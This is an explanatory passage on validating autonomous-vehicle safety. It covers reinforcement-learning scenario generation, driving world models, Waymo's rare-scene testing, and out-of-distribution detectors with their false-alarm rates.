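Simulation is the obvious way to search for variants of a crash scene. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations around the car under test, then corrected the results statistically for how often such situations occur in real traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving. But the danger came from familiar vehicles being driven badly, so the method alone would not produce a strange object or a missing road edge.

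World models can generate a wider range of scenes. A driving world model is a network that produces the sensor data a car would record as it moves, so a simulated car can brake earlier than the real one did.

However, the model learned from recordings that may contain few fire engines seen from the side. It could generate one that looks convincing to a person but reflects lidar incorrectly. Developers can check for this with the same control as for edited replays, using real scenes they kept out of the model's training.

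Being able to generate a rare scene is only the first step in fixing how a car handles it. In February 2026, Waymo presented a world model whose demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. Two months later, one of its cars slowed for floodwater and then drove into it. It isn't public whether Waymo had tested the car's software on generated floods, or whether such a test would have counted slowing down as a success.

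No published road trial seems to have isolated the effect of generated scenes on crashes. Waymo uses simulation heavily and has a low injury-crash rate, but it also changed its sensors, maps and software over the same years. A company could test the effect by comparing two matched groups of cars, one with software trained on generated scenes and one with software trained without them. Crashes in any one rare scene would be too few to compare, so the company would probably have to count warning signs such as late, hard braking.

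### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another approach is to have the car recognise unfamiliar scenes and drive more cautiously in them. In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that a network's highest class score tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, which gives a simple but unreliable warning. Later detectors mark the unfamiliar part of an image. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark of road images with unusual objects, the best scores have risen steeply since its release in 2021.

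A detector with a good benchmark score can still raise far too many false alarms on the road. One that finds 95% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images would raise about 360 false alarms an hour at ten images a second. Requiring several flagged images in a row removes many of them, but a strange shadow may stay in view for seconds and still trigger an alarm.

Such a detector would also have helped little in some of the crashes already examined. The Hondas and Hyundais that Ford's cars hit were ordinary vehicles, and the Cruise car recognised both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided. Detecting uncertainty also helps only if the car then gets the right answer. In Austin on 12 January, Waymo's software detected that it needed help and kept the car stationary while requesting it, but the answer was wrong and the car acted on it.
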